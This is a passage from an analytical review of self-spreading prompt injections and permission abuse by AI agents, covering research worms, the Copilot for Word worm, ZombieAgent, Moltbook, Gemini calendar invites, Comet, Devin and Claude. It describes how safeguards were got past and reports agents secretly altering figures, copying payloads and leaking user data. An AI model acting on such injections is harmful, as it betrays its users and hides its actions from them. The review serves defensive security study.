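The three papers give different impressions of how much the model matters. Zha and Wang found that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both complied every time, and concluded that the weakness is mainly in the agents' architecture. Two small models are thin evidence for this. In the AgentWorm trials, the attack's success rate ranged from 40 to 84% across models running inside the same software. In the chain experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not spread the payloads at all. The architecture keeps returning the injected text to the agent, but the model still affects whether the agent acts on it.

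Papadopoulos and colleagues find that the most advanced models tend to be less susceptible, with exceptions. GPT-5.4 resisted the AI supremacy payload in the coding team, but in the chain it was about as easy to infect with the four action payloads as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, so general ability is a poor guide to resistance. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both object to self-copying itself, whatever the payload does. Sonnet refused even harmless actions when they came with an order to spread them.

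This protection may be narrower than it appears. The payloads produced by the search contain open instructions for the agent to pass them on, which makes them easy to recognise. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a payload might work on Sonnet if it led the agent to spread it without any instruction to do so. Their coding experiment gives some reason for concern, since harmless ideas generally spread on all the models.

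Zhang and colleagues could not include Claude in their large trials because access and automated testing were restricted where they work. Their overall rate of 63% covers only the five models in those trials and might have been lower with different models.

### Whether harmful payloads spread less

The success of the attack varied with the harmful task, although Zhang and colleagues write that it did not. The attack succeeded in 71% of trials when the task was to collect details about the computer, 64% when it was to waste resources and 59% when it was to fetch new orders from the attacker. Each figure rests on 600 trials, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 12-point gap. The gap was much wider in some combinations. When the payload arrived as a chat message, GLM-5 collected details about the computer in 62% of trials and fetched new orders in 16%. Minimax-M2.5, by contrast, fetched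 new orders more often than it completed any other task.

This agrees better with *Mind Viruses*, in which harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones and on fewer models. A payload meant to steal secrets also failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5 after several attempts but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

However, harm seems to hold a payload back only if the model detects it, and an attacker can often disguise it. The payload that deleted a user's files did spread on Claude Haiku 4.5 after a search found a way to present the deletion as housekeeping. Zhang and colleagues likewise phrased all their tasks in neutral language to blend in with routine work.

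A payload's style may help disguise it. Many of the evolved mind viruses use science-fiction language about resonance, consciousness and survival, even when their subject is something else. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a model rewrite payloads without these themes, and the rewritten versions generally spread less well, especially the harmful ones, though some payloads spread well without the themes. The themes were about as common in freshly written payloads as in those that had survived selection, so they come mainly from the tendencies of the model that wrote the text.

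### Whether copies decay or improve

In AgentWorm, written copies grew weaker. *Mind Viruses* found that payloads with actions kept spreading at an almost constant rate. It also found some evidence that copies adapted in longer runs, because the versions that spread better left more descendants.

The difference comes partly from how the two groups obtained their payloads. Zhang and colleagues used fixed templates and did not optimise the wording. Papadopoulos and colleagues kept rewriting theirs and accepted only payloads that survived a chain of five hops, so these could be expected to copy well. Their search repeatedly produced an explicit order to reproduce the text exactly, which left little room for drift.

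Zha and Wang prepared payloads for agents that summarise or rephrase everything they pass on. They used one model to write candidates, a second to imitate summarising and a third to judge what remained. These payloads preserved more of their purpose than ordinary ones but still lost some of their exact wording, which suggests that a payload can work even after its wording changes. The paper gives no rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

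Some payloads that carried an idea kept both the idea and the call to share it for ten hops, while others lost the idea but kept spreading just as fast. One began as praise of American dominance and had become, after several hosts, a statement about the importance of the Linux system on which the agents were running. Hosts had merged it with the default text in SOUL.md and reworded it in terms that other agents would accept more easily.

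Zhang and colleagues' standard for success includes the harmful task, so such a copy would count as a failure. The attacker might agree, since the copy no longer does what he wanted. It is still a nuisance to the owner of the agents, because it can fill files and distract the agents from their work.

### A real but limited risk

Papadopoulos and colleagues judge that mind viruses pose "a real but currently limited risk". Effective payloads take effort to develop and often fail on another model. Harmful ones also have to overcome a model's training, which developers keep improving. In the team's tests, a short warning gave almost complete protection. Attackers also have simpler options. Where several agents share a computer, an attacker who controls one may already be able to control the machine, and would then gain nothing by persuading the others.

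The last argument is weaker inside a company, where the agent with access to the accounts may take messages only from other agents, so an outside attacker could reach it only through a chain of hosts. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention this case and add that once many agents are hosts, the owner may have to reset most of them at once, or the remaining hosts will reinfect the agents that were reset.

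The researchers' strongest evidence that the risk is limited comes from their local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the payload traveled in public posts instead of direct messages. The same search that had succeeded in the chain found no payload that spread. Agents were more suspicious of posts, and unrelated posts distracted them from the payload. Even when a post infected one agent, that agent's own posts infected no others. The researchers achieved moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only when the payload got agents to run an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md, so an ordinary program copied the payload.

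## Self-replication in products and in public use

*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) tested whether a payload can copy itself in software that offices already use, a question left open by experiments on assistants that researchers built. Hidden text in one document led Copilot for Word, Microsoft's assistant in its word processor, to copy that text into new documents that drew on the first.

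### A Word document that infects its successors

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, wrote his instructions in small white letters on a white page, so people who open the file see nothing unusual. But Copilot removes colour and font size before it passes the text to its language model, so the model receives the hidden sentences as ordinary text.

According to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*, the payload contained two instructions. The first was to halve every financial figure in the report Copilot was drafting. The second, presented as a way to track sources and keep the text readable, was to copy the payload into the new document and conceal it. Copilot followed both instructions without mentioning them to the user.

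Suppose Marta downloads a market analysis that contains such a payload and asks Copilot to draft a quarterly report from it. The report then contains the payload too. If Tomas drafts a budget from her report, his file can also become a carrier. Deleting the market analysis would not stop the spread, because iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the chain kept working after the original file was gone.

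In a mode called Work IQ, Copilot searches the user's cloud drive, OneDrive, for relevant files, so it can pick up the market analysis carrying the injected instructions even if Marta doesn't choose it. The attacker only needs a way to get a file to her, not access to her Microsoft account.

Each step in the spread still requires a person to act. Smith, in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, stresses that Måløy did not show that receiving, previewing or opening a document is enough to spread the infection. The hidden instructions take effect when someone drafts or edits with Copilot and the infected document is among the sources. To reach another user, someone must also share the new file or save it where a colleague's Copilot can find it.

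These steps limit how fast the payload can multiply. Even if Copilot followed the injected instructions every time, the number of new carriers would grow only if the average carrier became a source for more than one further Copilot document. If Marta always drafts a monthly report from the previous month's, each report is the source for only one other, so the payload would survive from month to month without multiplying.

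The harmful task in the demonstration might also expose the payload. If each new report takes its figures from the last one, Copilot halves them again at every hop, so a million euros becomes 125,000 after three hops, and someone in the accounts department will probably notice. A payload that changed one figure slightly, or only copied itself, could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Microsoft's two fixes

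Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, with videos, steps to reproduce it and the exact prompts. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. In early April it released a new version of Copilot's editing feature, which stopped Måløy's original payload. He got a reworded payload through the same week, and Microsoft opened a second case.

Microsoft made the second fix on 14 July by moving Copilot for Word to a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Måløy had defeated the fix by the next day. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* reports that his new wording worked on GPT-5.6, an even newer model. iTnews and TechRadar write only that he broke the fix "using" GPT-5.6, which could also mean that the model helped him find the wording.

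Researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. Måløy extended the period twice and published on 28 July, after 144 days, but left out the payload's wording. The attack still worked that day with modified prompts.

Microsoft, however, told The Register, a technology news site, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher." Both statements can be true, because Microsoft had blocked the prompts Måløy first sent in, but he could still write others that had the same effect. Microsoft gave no date for a complete fix, and Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, still described the attack as unfixed on 1 August. It is unclear whether Microsoft has fixed it since.

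Måløy doubts that a better model will close this vulnerability. A model has to read a text to judge whether it is an attack, and by then the text is already influencing the judgement. A second model that checks the first has the same weakness. Microsoft made a similar point in June, writing that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary." Måløy's argument shows that a model's judgement will sometimes fail, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of checks. For example, ordinary software can look for white text in a finished document without interpreting the words, although it would also flag some harmless templates.

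Måløy calls his attack one of the first public demonstrations of a self-propagating AI worm in a mainstream office suite, which is a reasonably careful claim. Willison (2026), a software developer and longtime writer on prompt injection, had often seen hidden white text, for example in job applications, but never any designed to copy itself. Morris II had copied itself two years earlier, but in an e-mail assistant that its creators wrote for the purpose.

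### ZombieAgent and the attacker's mail server

In January 2026, the security firm Radware described attacks on ChatGPT that exploit its connectors and long-term memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* divides them into four types, and only the fourth involves spread.

The first two attacks steal data through instructions in an e-mail or a shared file. The third requires the user to give ChatGPT a file prepared by the attacker, but only once. ChatGPT then stores the attacker's rules in its memory and carries out their task before it answers any later question, even in a new chat. Radware also used this method to alter a stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

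In the fourth attack, an e-mail gets ChatGPT to collect addresses from the user's inbox and send them to a server the attacker controls, which then sends the same e-mail to each address. ChatGPT reads the e-mail when the user asks for something that involves Gmail, so this attack too depends on what users ask for.

In the ZombieAgent attack, ChatGPT never writes out the payload. It uses its access to the inbox to supply a list of addresses, and an ordinary program then sends the emails. This is permission abuse followed by bulk mail, not self-replication. Brodt and colleagues' original label, permission abuse, therefore fits Radware's description better than their revised one.

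As in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the attacker's server prevents copying errors but gives defenders a connection to block. ChatGPT also doesn't need permission to send e-mail, and the attacker can pick out one company's addresses. But his e-mail lacks the advantage of coming from a colleague's real account, and filters may stop it.

Radware provides good evidence for the data theft. It reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports, and submitted an improved version of the attack on 29 September 2025. Bugcrowd reproduced the flaw the next day. Radware reports a success rate of 100% for the improved version, but does not say how many attempts it made or which of the four attacks it tested.

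The evidence for spread is weaker. Radware writes that it demonstrated the propagation technique, but it does not report a second user whose ChatGPT obeyed the forwarded e-mail, or give a number of hops. The claim that the attack would spread through a whole organisation is an inference from the separate steps. The claim that other connectors, such as Slack or Outlook, would work equally well is also an inference, because the demonstrations focused on Gmail. Radware also presents the planted memory and the onward e-mail as separate attacks. Combining them so that ChatGPT repeatedly hands over new addresses seems possible, but Radware does not report trying it.

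Before Radware's report, OpenAI had already stopped ChatGPT from adding data to a web address before opening it, a method earlier attackers had used to extract information. It had also stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat after using a connector. Radware found a way around the first restriction, and the second still allowed ChatGPT to use its memory first and a connector afterwards.

OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report. Radware does not describe what OpenAI changed. The fix may have blocked only the particular method used to get data out, or it may have limited how memory and connectors work together. The second kind of fix would protect much better against a variant of the attack.

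### Injections on a social network for agents

Researchers can demonstrate that an attack works on a product, but they have to observe real use to learn whether anybody carries it out. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, seemed like an obvious place to do this, since agents there read one another's posts all day and people mostly watch.

The often repeated figure that about 2.6% of sampled Moltbook posts contained injections comes from *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* by Riegler and Gautam (2026), two researchers at the Simula institutes in Oslo. They collected 19,802 posts by 8,827 agents from 28 to 31 January 2026 and counted 506 with embedded instructions meant to manipulate the agents that read them.

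One account wrote 60 of the posts, and 59 of those were duplicates. They contained hidden instructions to upvote the post and follow certain accounts. Because the same account posted all the copies, they are evidence only of spam, though someone searching Moltbook for repeated injections might mistake them for a worm. The instructions also did not require a reader to copy anything. An agent that obeyed would have made the post more prominent and brought it more readers, but would not have created another post carrying the instructions.

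Riegler and Gautam counted posts that contained injected instructions, but did not measure whether agents read, obeyed or copied them. They write that an agent "could" carry out unintended actions if it processed such a post without safeguards, but do not report how many did. To show spread, a researcher would have to find the same payload in posts by accounts with different owners, and show that each account had read an earlier copy before posting its own.

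Riegler and Gautam's abstract describes manipulation between AI systems as "both effective and scalable", which is a stronger claim than their data support. Their evidence is that a single account produced 17 of the 28 comments with injected commands (61%). This shows how active the account was, not how many agents it persuaded. Upvotes can't be used to measure persuasion instead because, as Riegler and Gautam acknowledge, vote manipulation may explain some of the enormous totals.

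The report also raises the possibility that most of Moltbook's 1.5 million registered accounts form a dormant botnet, a group of machines that an attacker could activate with injections. However, a registered account may not have a running agent behind it, and a human may have told an agent what to post. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler has since described Moltbook as a messy place where humans manipulate the bots and the bots manipulate each other.

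Counts of injections also differ widely. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a self-published analysis of 137,014 items from Moltbook, reports injections in 10.07% of its extended collection, about four times the share that the Oslo researchers found. The two collections cover different material, and small changes in the definition of an injection can greatly change the count on a site where accounts constantly urge each other to follow, upvote and buy.

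Zenity Labs, a group of security researchers, obtained better evidence of obedience by posting links to its own website in several Moltbook forums. Within a week, agents at more than 1,000 distinct endpoints had opened the links, with over 1,600 visits in total, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents*. For each visit, an agent had read the post during one of its scheduled checks and followed the link without human involvement.

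The experiment shows that a post can get many agents to act, but the rate of obedience can't be calculated because nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored the links. Opening a link is also a much more ordinary request for an agent than publishing a stranger's text word for word under its own name. The researchers deliberately limited the experiment to harmless visits, so it didn't test whether the same agents would have passed the posts on.

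### Injections on the open web

By the end of 2025, criminals had at least tried to use injections. In December, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page told any AI system that reviewed advertisements to approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of a malicious injection aimed at such a system.

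The page contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways so that at least one might get past a filter. As with the duplicates on Moltbook, the attacker, not the injection, produced the repetition. The page shows that a scammer thought the attempt worthwhile, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an injection has deceived an ad checker in actual use.

In a later analysis of injections found across the web, Unit 42 describes twelve further cases, whose aims included getting agents to buy running shoes, donate money, delete databases and praise a spa. None was designed to make a model copy the injection. The most common aim in the wider data, at 28.6%, was to make the model produce irrelevant output, usually as a prank or a protest against automated reading. Unit 42 ranked the attacks by intent because it had little information about which ones succeeded.

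Microsoft found that 31 companies had put hidden instructions into "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button gives the assistant text meant to make it remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft collected more than 50 different prompts of this kind. They are designed to persist in the assistant's memory for one user, and the company reaches another user when that person clicks its button.

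### Whether an outbreak has occurred

Confirming an outbreak would require evidence that one person's assistant copied a payload and that other people's assistants followed the copies, without researchers arranging the chain. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it had seen no sign of self-copying injections in real incidents. At the end of July, Smith noted that Måløy's work contained no evidence of attacks on real organisations. The injections that Unit 42, Microsoft and the Oslo researchers found in public use did not form a chain of hosts either. The survey's count of lateral movement is rising, but it consists largely of demonstrations.

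These statements don't prove that no outbreak has happened, and a small one could easily have escaped notice. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a search in which Google drew on two to three billion crawled web pages a month. The search covered blogs, forums and comment sections but not social media. A crawler of public pages also does not reach private mailboxes or company documents, where Morris II and the Word payload would spread.

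A company's usual tools would not help much. Smith points out that a malware scan can report a document as clean when it contains hidden instructions, and that Word's Document Inspector misses white text on a white background. A security team that noticed one altered report might attribute it to a mistake by the model or by the person who drafted it.

Poor detection is a much weaker explanation for why no large outbreak has been reported. A payload that copies itself leaves its text in every carrier, so anyone who finds one copy can help others search for the rest. Harmful tasks also produce complaints. If a payload halved the revenue figures of thousands of companies, some would suspect a cause other than a typing error.

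A bigger reason is probably that assistants rarely obey injected instructions. Of the methods for overcoming safeguards in its data, Unit 42 classed 85.2% as social engineering, which includes crude claims to special authority. Zenity Labs found in its tests that posts with a story worked on agents while crude injections did not. The most common attempts on the public web may be the ones that assistants resist best. But this resistance gives little protection against a skilled attacker, and Måløy needed only a day to get past a new model.

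The need for human action slows spread in offices. Someone has to ask ChatGPT about the mail or give Copilot a file, and an attacker can't control when either happens. Each pause also gives people time to notice the payload. Agents on Moltbook, however, check for new posts on a schedule, and OpenClaw loads its agents' instruction files automatically, so a payload there could in principle pass through several hosts overnight. Payloads still mostly failed when Papadopoulos and colleagues imitated Moltbook, so the need for human action can't be the only thing that limits spread.

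The Next Web reports more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, and Radware puts ChatGPT's users at over 800 million a week. But R depends on how many assistants can both read text from other people's assistants and write where still others will read it, and no public figure exists for that. Many users have never connected a mailbox, and many of those who have connected one still read each reply before sending it. Assistants can also have more connections than their owners think. Agents that people believed to be isolated have exchanged messages through shared boards.

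Attackers may have little use for a worm. The swindler with the glasses and the companies with the buttons want many assistants to read one text, and a public web page achieves that without any copying. Each assistant has to follow the page's instructions only once, and the page's owner can reword them whenever a model changes. An attacker has no control over copies in other people's files, so those keep the old wording. They may also lose the part that earns the attacker money, and they draw attention to the attacker as they multiply.

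This, together with the low odds that several assistants in a row will obey, seems the strongest explanation for the injections seen so far. It applies less to an attacker who wants to reach places inside a company where he cannot write directly.

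## Permission abuse across applications and devices

The first assistant that reads an injected instruction may already have access to other applications and devices, so an attacker may not need the instruction to copy itself to reach them. Suppose Marta's assistant can read her e-mail, open the firm's cloud drive and set the office heating. If it obeys an instruction injected into an e-mail, the attacker can reach the drive and the heating too. The instruction stays in the e-mail, and the assistant acts with permissions Marta gave it for her own convenience.

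Permission abuse creates no new hosts, so an attacker who wants a thousand victims must get his text to a thousand assistants himself. But he can do more damage to each victim, and the possible damage grows with every application the user connects to the assistant.

### Four ways to go further

An injected instruction can extend an attack in four directions while using only one person's access.

| Where the attack goes | Example | Access it uses | What arrives there |
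|---|---|---|---|
| Another agent in the same application | From Gemini's calendar agent to its smart-home agent | The assistant's ability to call its own agents | A request for a task |
| Another application on the same device | From Gemini to Zoom on a phone | Permission to open links | A link |
| Another service that the user is logged in to | From GitHub to Gmail | The user's open sessions | Clicks and typed text |
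| A separate physical device | From Gemini to a motorised window | The user's smart-home account | A command to open |

One attack can use several agents. For example, to open a window through Gemini, an attacker needs the calendar agent to deliver the injected instructions and then the smart-home agent to send the command.

Brodt and colleagues treat the first two directions as on-device lateral movement. They count control of a window or a boiler as "physical impact", which belongs to the last stage of the attack, actions on objective. This makes sense because a window contains no language model and cannot pass injected instructions on. However, it means the survey's column for lateral movement doesn't show which attacks reached physical devices.

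### An invitation in the calendar

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked the consumer versions of Google's Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts.

Gemini has a main model, called the orchestrator, and specialised agents for services such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Home. The orchestrator responds to the user, plans the work and calls the agents. Google built in two restrictions to keep an attack on one agent from reaching the others. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and it receives only the agent's output.

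The calendar agent's output includes the titles of the user's meetings. Nassi and colleagues sent invitations with the payload in the title. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent passed that title to the orchestrator along with the others. The payload moved from one model's input to another's, but only inside one user's assistant.

The attacker needs to know the victim's e-mail address, and the invitation must appear in the victim's calendar. Google lets users choose whether to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people keep the default setting, but give no figures. They also note Google's warning that the known-senders setting may reveal to people that they are not in the user's contacts, which could put some users off. The setting gives no protection against a spouse, a boss or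 a former friend, and several of the attacks would interest such people more than they would a stranger.

### Why the action waits for a reply

The payload contained an instruction for Gemini to open a window after the user next wrote something ordinary, such as a word of thanks. An instruction to open it at once would have triggered the restrictions on starting one agent from another. When the user wrote such a message, the orchestrator called the smart-home agent and the window opened.

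Brodt and colleagues explain this delay as a way around a defence called plan-then-execute. Under this defence, the software plans its steps from the user's request before it reads any outside text, and that text cannot add steps. If the user asks for a list of meetings, for example, the payload cannot add a step that opens a window. But the defence protects only one request at a time. The user's next message starts a new plan, and by then the payload is part of the conversation the orchestrator works from.

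The delay also hides the cause, because somebody who thanks an assistant and then sees the lights come on has little reason to suspect a meeting invitation. Nassi and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger used delayed action to plant text in Gemini's long-term memory.

The attack works only if the user asks about their calendar and then replies to the answer. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack, because people check their meetings several times a day without being lured into it. A user who reads the list of meetings and closes the conversation is safe that time, but the invitation stays in the calendar, so the attack can still work the next time they ask.

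### From the assistant to the phone's camera

On Android phones, Gemini can also open other applications. Nassi and colleagues used this to start Zoom and join an attacker's meeting, streaming video of the user from the phone's camera. The attack did not work on iPhones, because it relies on permissions that Android gives the assistant.

The video required Gemini to have permission to open a link and Zoom to have permission to use the camera. A user could have good reasons to grant both. Someone who checked only Gemini's permissions would not discover that an invitation could turn on the camera, so the permissions of every application the assistant can open also matter.

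The attacker could also exploit the phone's web browser. When Gemini opened a web address for him, his server received the phone's IP address, from which he could estimate the user's location. In another test, the web address contained the titles of six of the user's meetings. A third test started a file download, but the paper does not report that the phone ran the file.

Nassi and colleagues sort their fourteen scenarios into five classes. In short-term context poisoning, the payload changes what the assistant tells the user in the current conversation. In long-term memory poisoning, it changes what the assistant stores for later conversations. In tool misuse, the agent that delivered the payload uses its own tools against the user, for example when the calendar agent deletes a meeting. Only the last two classes take the attack across a boundary, to a different agent in automatic agent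 invocation and to a different application in automatic app invocation.

| Class | Outcome | Risk before | Estimated risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive content | High | Low |
| Short-term context poisoning | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
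| Tool misuse | Deleted or added meetings | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opened windows | Critical | Medium |
| Automatic agent invocation | Boiler switched on; lights switched on (two scenarios) | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Video of the user; stolen e-mail; a worm (three scenarios) | Critical | Medium |
| Automatic app invocation | Stolen meeting details | Very high | Medium |
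| Automatic app invocation | User's location | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloaded file | Medium | Very low |

### What the risk ratings mean

The ratings follow a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a car-industry standard, and combine the impact of an attack with its likelihood. Impact is the worst of four scores, for financial loss, disruption, safety and privacy. For example, an open window is rated critical on privacy grounds, because someone could photograph the resident through it. Its safety score, which reflects the risk of a burglar climbing in, is only the second-highest.

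Likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 (hardest for the attacker) to 3 (easiest). They cover the equipment, expertise, opportunity, inside knowledge, preparation time and user involvement that an attack requires. Most of the fourteen attacks average 2.5, or "very likely", because the attacker needs a laptop, degree-level computing skill, an e-mail address and less than a day. Likelihood here measures how easy an attack is to attempt, and the paper doesn't report how often the attacks succeed.

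Nassi and colleagues rate 73% of the risks as high or above, but their list has ten out of fourteen, or 71%. They also count all fourteen scenarios as demonstrated, but describe experiments for only eleven. For the other three, they infer phishing from the spam test, take disinformation from Rehberger's earlier work, and propose a worm that would work much like ZombieAgent, with the attacker's server sending the new e-mails.

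The "after" ratings are estimates of the risk if Google adopted five defences that the paper proposes, including user confirmation and isolation between agents. They do not measure the effect of anything Google did. Nassi and colleagues assume that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of graphics processors, knowledge of how the defences work and several months of preparation. This assumption lowers the average likelihood score to 1.17, or "unlikely".

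The limit for "unlikely" is 1.2, so the estimate has almost no margin. If the preparation took three weeks instead of several months, the score would rise to 1.33, and all six risks now rated medium would return to high. When the attacks succeeded, Gemini's agents were already sharing only their output, a restriction much like the proposed isolation. Any real reduction in risk would therefore have to come mainly from the other defences.

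### Google's changes and the next invitation

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. By late June, Google had expanded the confirmations that Gemini requests before sensitive actions, including those that control devices or involve several applications. It had also improved its handling of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out injected instructions. Google says that it reran the original attacks with many variations and confirmed that the defences held, but its statement includes no numbers. Google also calls the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on its products.

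Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes indirect injections as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against. The security firm Miggo demonstrated that difficulty in January 2026, when it got another calendar invitation past Gemini's defences. The payload did nothing until the user asked a routine question about the day's schedule, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Gemini then wrote summaries of private meetings into a new calendar event, which the attacker could see in some companies' configurations. According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, said the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the first one. Google confirmed the finding and blocked the attack.

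Miggo's attack was a case of tool misuse that stayed inside the calendar. Nothing in the reports suggests that attackers could again reach Zoom or a window, so Google's confirmations may have worked where they applied. But the attack makes the estimate of several months and a computing cluster look too optimistic. The payload was simple, according to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, even though Google's defences by then overlapped with those in the paper.

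Nassi and colleagues also expect attacks that need no invitation. An attacker could put a payload in the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps, where it would reach anyone who asked Gemini for somewhere to eat nearby. They call such a listing a "digital mine", but they did not test one.

### From a bug report into a mailbox

Gemini reached other applications through functions that Google had built for the purpose. An AI browser's agent doesn't need such functions because it can use any website where the user is logged in.

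In *IdentityMesh*, Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg (2025) demonstrated this on Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. They wrote a problem report on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and disguised the payload as instructions for fixing the bug. When a developer reviewed the report with Comet's help, the browser's agent went to Gmail, read the developer's latest e-mail and pasted it into a public comment under the report, where the attacker could read it. Neither website had a flaw, and each received only requests from a properly logged-in user.

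IdentityMesh is the name for this merging of separate logins. A person has one identity on GitHub and another in Gmail, and each service checks only its own. The agent holds both identities at once, and Lanyado and colleagues argue that it does not treat them as separate.

Browsers have long guarded against such leaks with the same-origin policy, which stops a program on one website from reading a user's data on another. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that the policy relies on a human deciding what passes between sites. The agent now makes that decision, so the browser is working as designed when the agent reads on one site and writes on another. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the results with older web attacks that the industry took years to build defences against.

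Lanyado and colleagues work for Lasso, which sells protection against these attacks, and they report neither a success rate nor a response from Perplexity. But their general finding has independent support from an audit of Comet, in which the security firm Trail of Bits found four injection techniques that could extract private data from Gmail. Cybersecurity Help's *New agentic browser attack lets emails trigger Google Drive wipe* describes a destructive attack, in which an e-mail led Comet to delete the contents of a user's Google Drive. The user had asked the agent to go through the mail and complete any organising tasks, the kind of wide latitude that OpenAI advises against.

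Newer browser agents have the same weakness. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* summarises demonstrations from August 2026 in which a social media comment misdirected OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser and an e-mail misdirected Claude in Chrome. The agents acted inside sessions already open on services such as Slack, WhatsApp and Amazon. PointGuard AI is another security vendor, and its summary is weaker evidence than a technical report.

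A second scenario in *IdentityMesh* shows how permission abuse can spread an attack to other people. A company's support agent reads a customer's bug report and posts a notice in a Slack channel. Text injected into the report makes the agent include a malicious link, which is meant to deceive human colleagues rather than instruct their assistants.

### What happens on a machine

Rehberger's demonstrations on his website, Embrace The Red, show attackers gaining access to whole machines. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, works on a computer in the cloud and has a tool that makes a program on that computer available to the internet, which developers need to show somebody an unfinished website. In one demonstration, *AI Kill Chain in Action*, a web page led Devin to publish all the files on its machine and send the address to the attacker.

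Devin refused at first. Rehberger succeeded after he split the task between two pages, so that neither part looked especially harmful. He reported the problem to Cognition on 6 April 2025, and the company acknowledged it within days but did not answer his later questions. He published it after more than 120 days, when no fix had been announced. Adversa AI's *Devin Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's assessment, reports that Devin's documented default settings still have no approval step for actions. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes the same kind of weakness in another agent, Manus.

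In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and running commands. Within days, Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* described a web page that got Claude to download a remote-control program and start it. Claude had objected to a more technical version of the request, but it accepted one that resembled the tricks scammers use on ordinary computer users. When Claude couldn't find the downloaded file, it searched for it.

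*Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025) describes no change that Anthropic made in response to the report. The company closed the case as "Informative" because its documentation already warned of the risk. TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable* quotes the warning, which leaves protection to customers by advising them to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions.

In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed two weeks of Rehberger's reports on coding agents and noticed that many vendors had not fixed the flaws. He thought that fixing most of these would have made the tools much less useful. Devin's publishing tool fits this description, although it would remain mostly as useful if it asked the user before each publication.

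Brodt and colleagues' survey lists the Claude demonstration twice. The October 2024 entry lists no lateral movement. The December 2025 entry, which is for a talk where Rehberger presented the demonstration again, lists permission abuse. The first entry seems more accurate, because the program ran on the machine that Claude was already operating. Without the second entry and the two doubtful cases discussed earlier, lateral movement occurred in five of the 21 recent cases, or 24%, and the increase since 2024 disappears.

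### Commanding a device and running code on it

The open window and the remote-control program differ in what the attacker gains and in what the owner has to do afterwards, although news reports may describe both as an attack that reached a device.

When an injected instruction opens a motorised window, the window receives the same command as when its owner uses the smart-home application. Although the window is a separate device, the attacker controls it only through the owner's account. He can make it do only what the application offers, and he leaves nothing behind in it. The owner can close the window, delete the invitation that carried the instruction and start a new conversation.

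With the remote-control program, the attacker can do almost anything that the account running it is allowed to do. The program keeps working after the conversation ends, and deleting the web page doesn't remove it, so the owner has to clean or rebuild the machine. This attack did not spread to another device, because the program ran on the machine the agent was already using.

Devin's published files fall in between. The attacker can read the files until somebody closes the connection, but he doesn't run a program of his own. If the files include passwords or access keys, he can use those to enter other systems. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, in which Devin downloads and runs malware, mentions this as a possible next step. Entering other systems with stolen credentials doesn't involve the language model.

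A coding agent can also prepare an attack on another agent on the same machine. Rehberger's slides show a project folder that holds the settings of two coding agents, and one agent can change the other's settings. Some agents' settings determine which commands they may run without asking, so the first agent needs only its ordinary permission to write files to give the second more freedom than its user intended.

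An incident report that uses "cross-device" should name the machine that acted and state whether that machine carried out a command through an account or ran the attacker's code, because a command through an account calls for changing what the assistant may do in that account, while running the attacker's code calls for investigating the machine.

### A worm that persuades nobody

In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto presented a worm that uses a language model to break into computers (Guan, Blanchard et al., *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The model studies each target, looks for a weakness and works out an attack. After gaining control of a machine, the worm installs and runs a copy of itself there, which then attacks other devices.

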